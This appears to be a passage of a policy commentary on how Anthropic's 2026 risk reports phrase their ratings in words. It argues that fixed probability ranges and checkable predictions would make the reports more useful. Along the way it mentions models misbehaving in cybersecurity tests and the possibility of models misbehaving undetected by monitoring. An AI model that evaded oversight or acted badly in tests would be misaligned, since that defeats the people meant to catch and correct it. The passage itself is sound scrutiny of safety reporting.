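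According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments would probably still support "very low". It attributes the uncertainty to incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. A reader would naturally take the new label to mean that the danger had grown. With numbers, the company could have shown that only its uncertainty had grown, for example by leaving its best guess at 1 in 1,000 and raising the top of its range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

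It can be hard even to establish which word applied when. ai.rud.is lists the August rating for automated research as unchanged at "low", but METR (2026) says the February report argued that this risk was "very low". If METR is right, the rating went up and a careful reader at ai.rud.is missed the change.

The August report also combines several verbal ratings. Anthropic breaks the risk from misaligned models into parts, much as the cyber researchers did with attacks. For kinds of misalignment already observed, it rates the chance that they exist as high, the chance that they would lead to severe harm as low, and the chance that Anthropic would fail to stop the harm as also low. Multiplying the last two gives 1 in 100 if "low" means 1 in 10, and 1 in a million if it means 1 in 1,000. Both readings are reasonable, and their results differ by a factor of 10,000.

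Outsiders can partly check the argument behind a rating. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded that the February report did not adequately support "very low" for automated research, and it didn't need a number to reach that valuable finding. But much of the August argument about misalignment depends on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave undetected by Anthropic's monitoring. The public can't test this claim. Anthropic has caught no such behavior, but that is weaker evidence if the behavior would be hard to catch.

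Adding probabilities to the levels wouldn't have prevented every mistake. Anthropic had to revise its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered that its classifiers had not been running on contractors' chats. A probability based on the assumption that they were running on those chats would have been wrong too.

Anthropic could make its ratings more useful without claiming much more precision. It could publish a range for each word, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year for "very low", and keep the ranges fixed across reports. Readers could then compare reports, and other companies could adopt the same scale. Anthropic could also include predictions that can be checked before the next report, such as how many outsiders will bypass its safeguards or what share of chats its classifiers will cover. If the February report had estimated that coverage, readers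 could have seen from the August disclosure how far off the estimate was.
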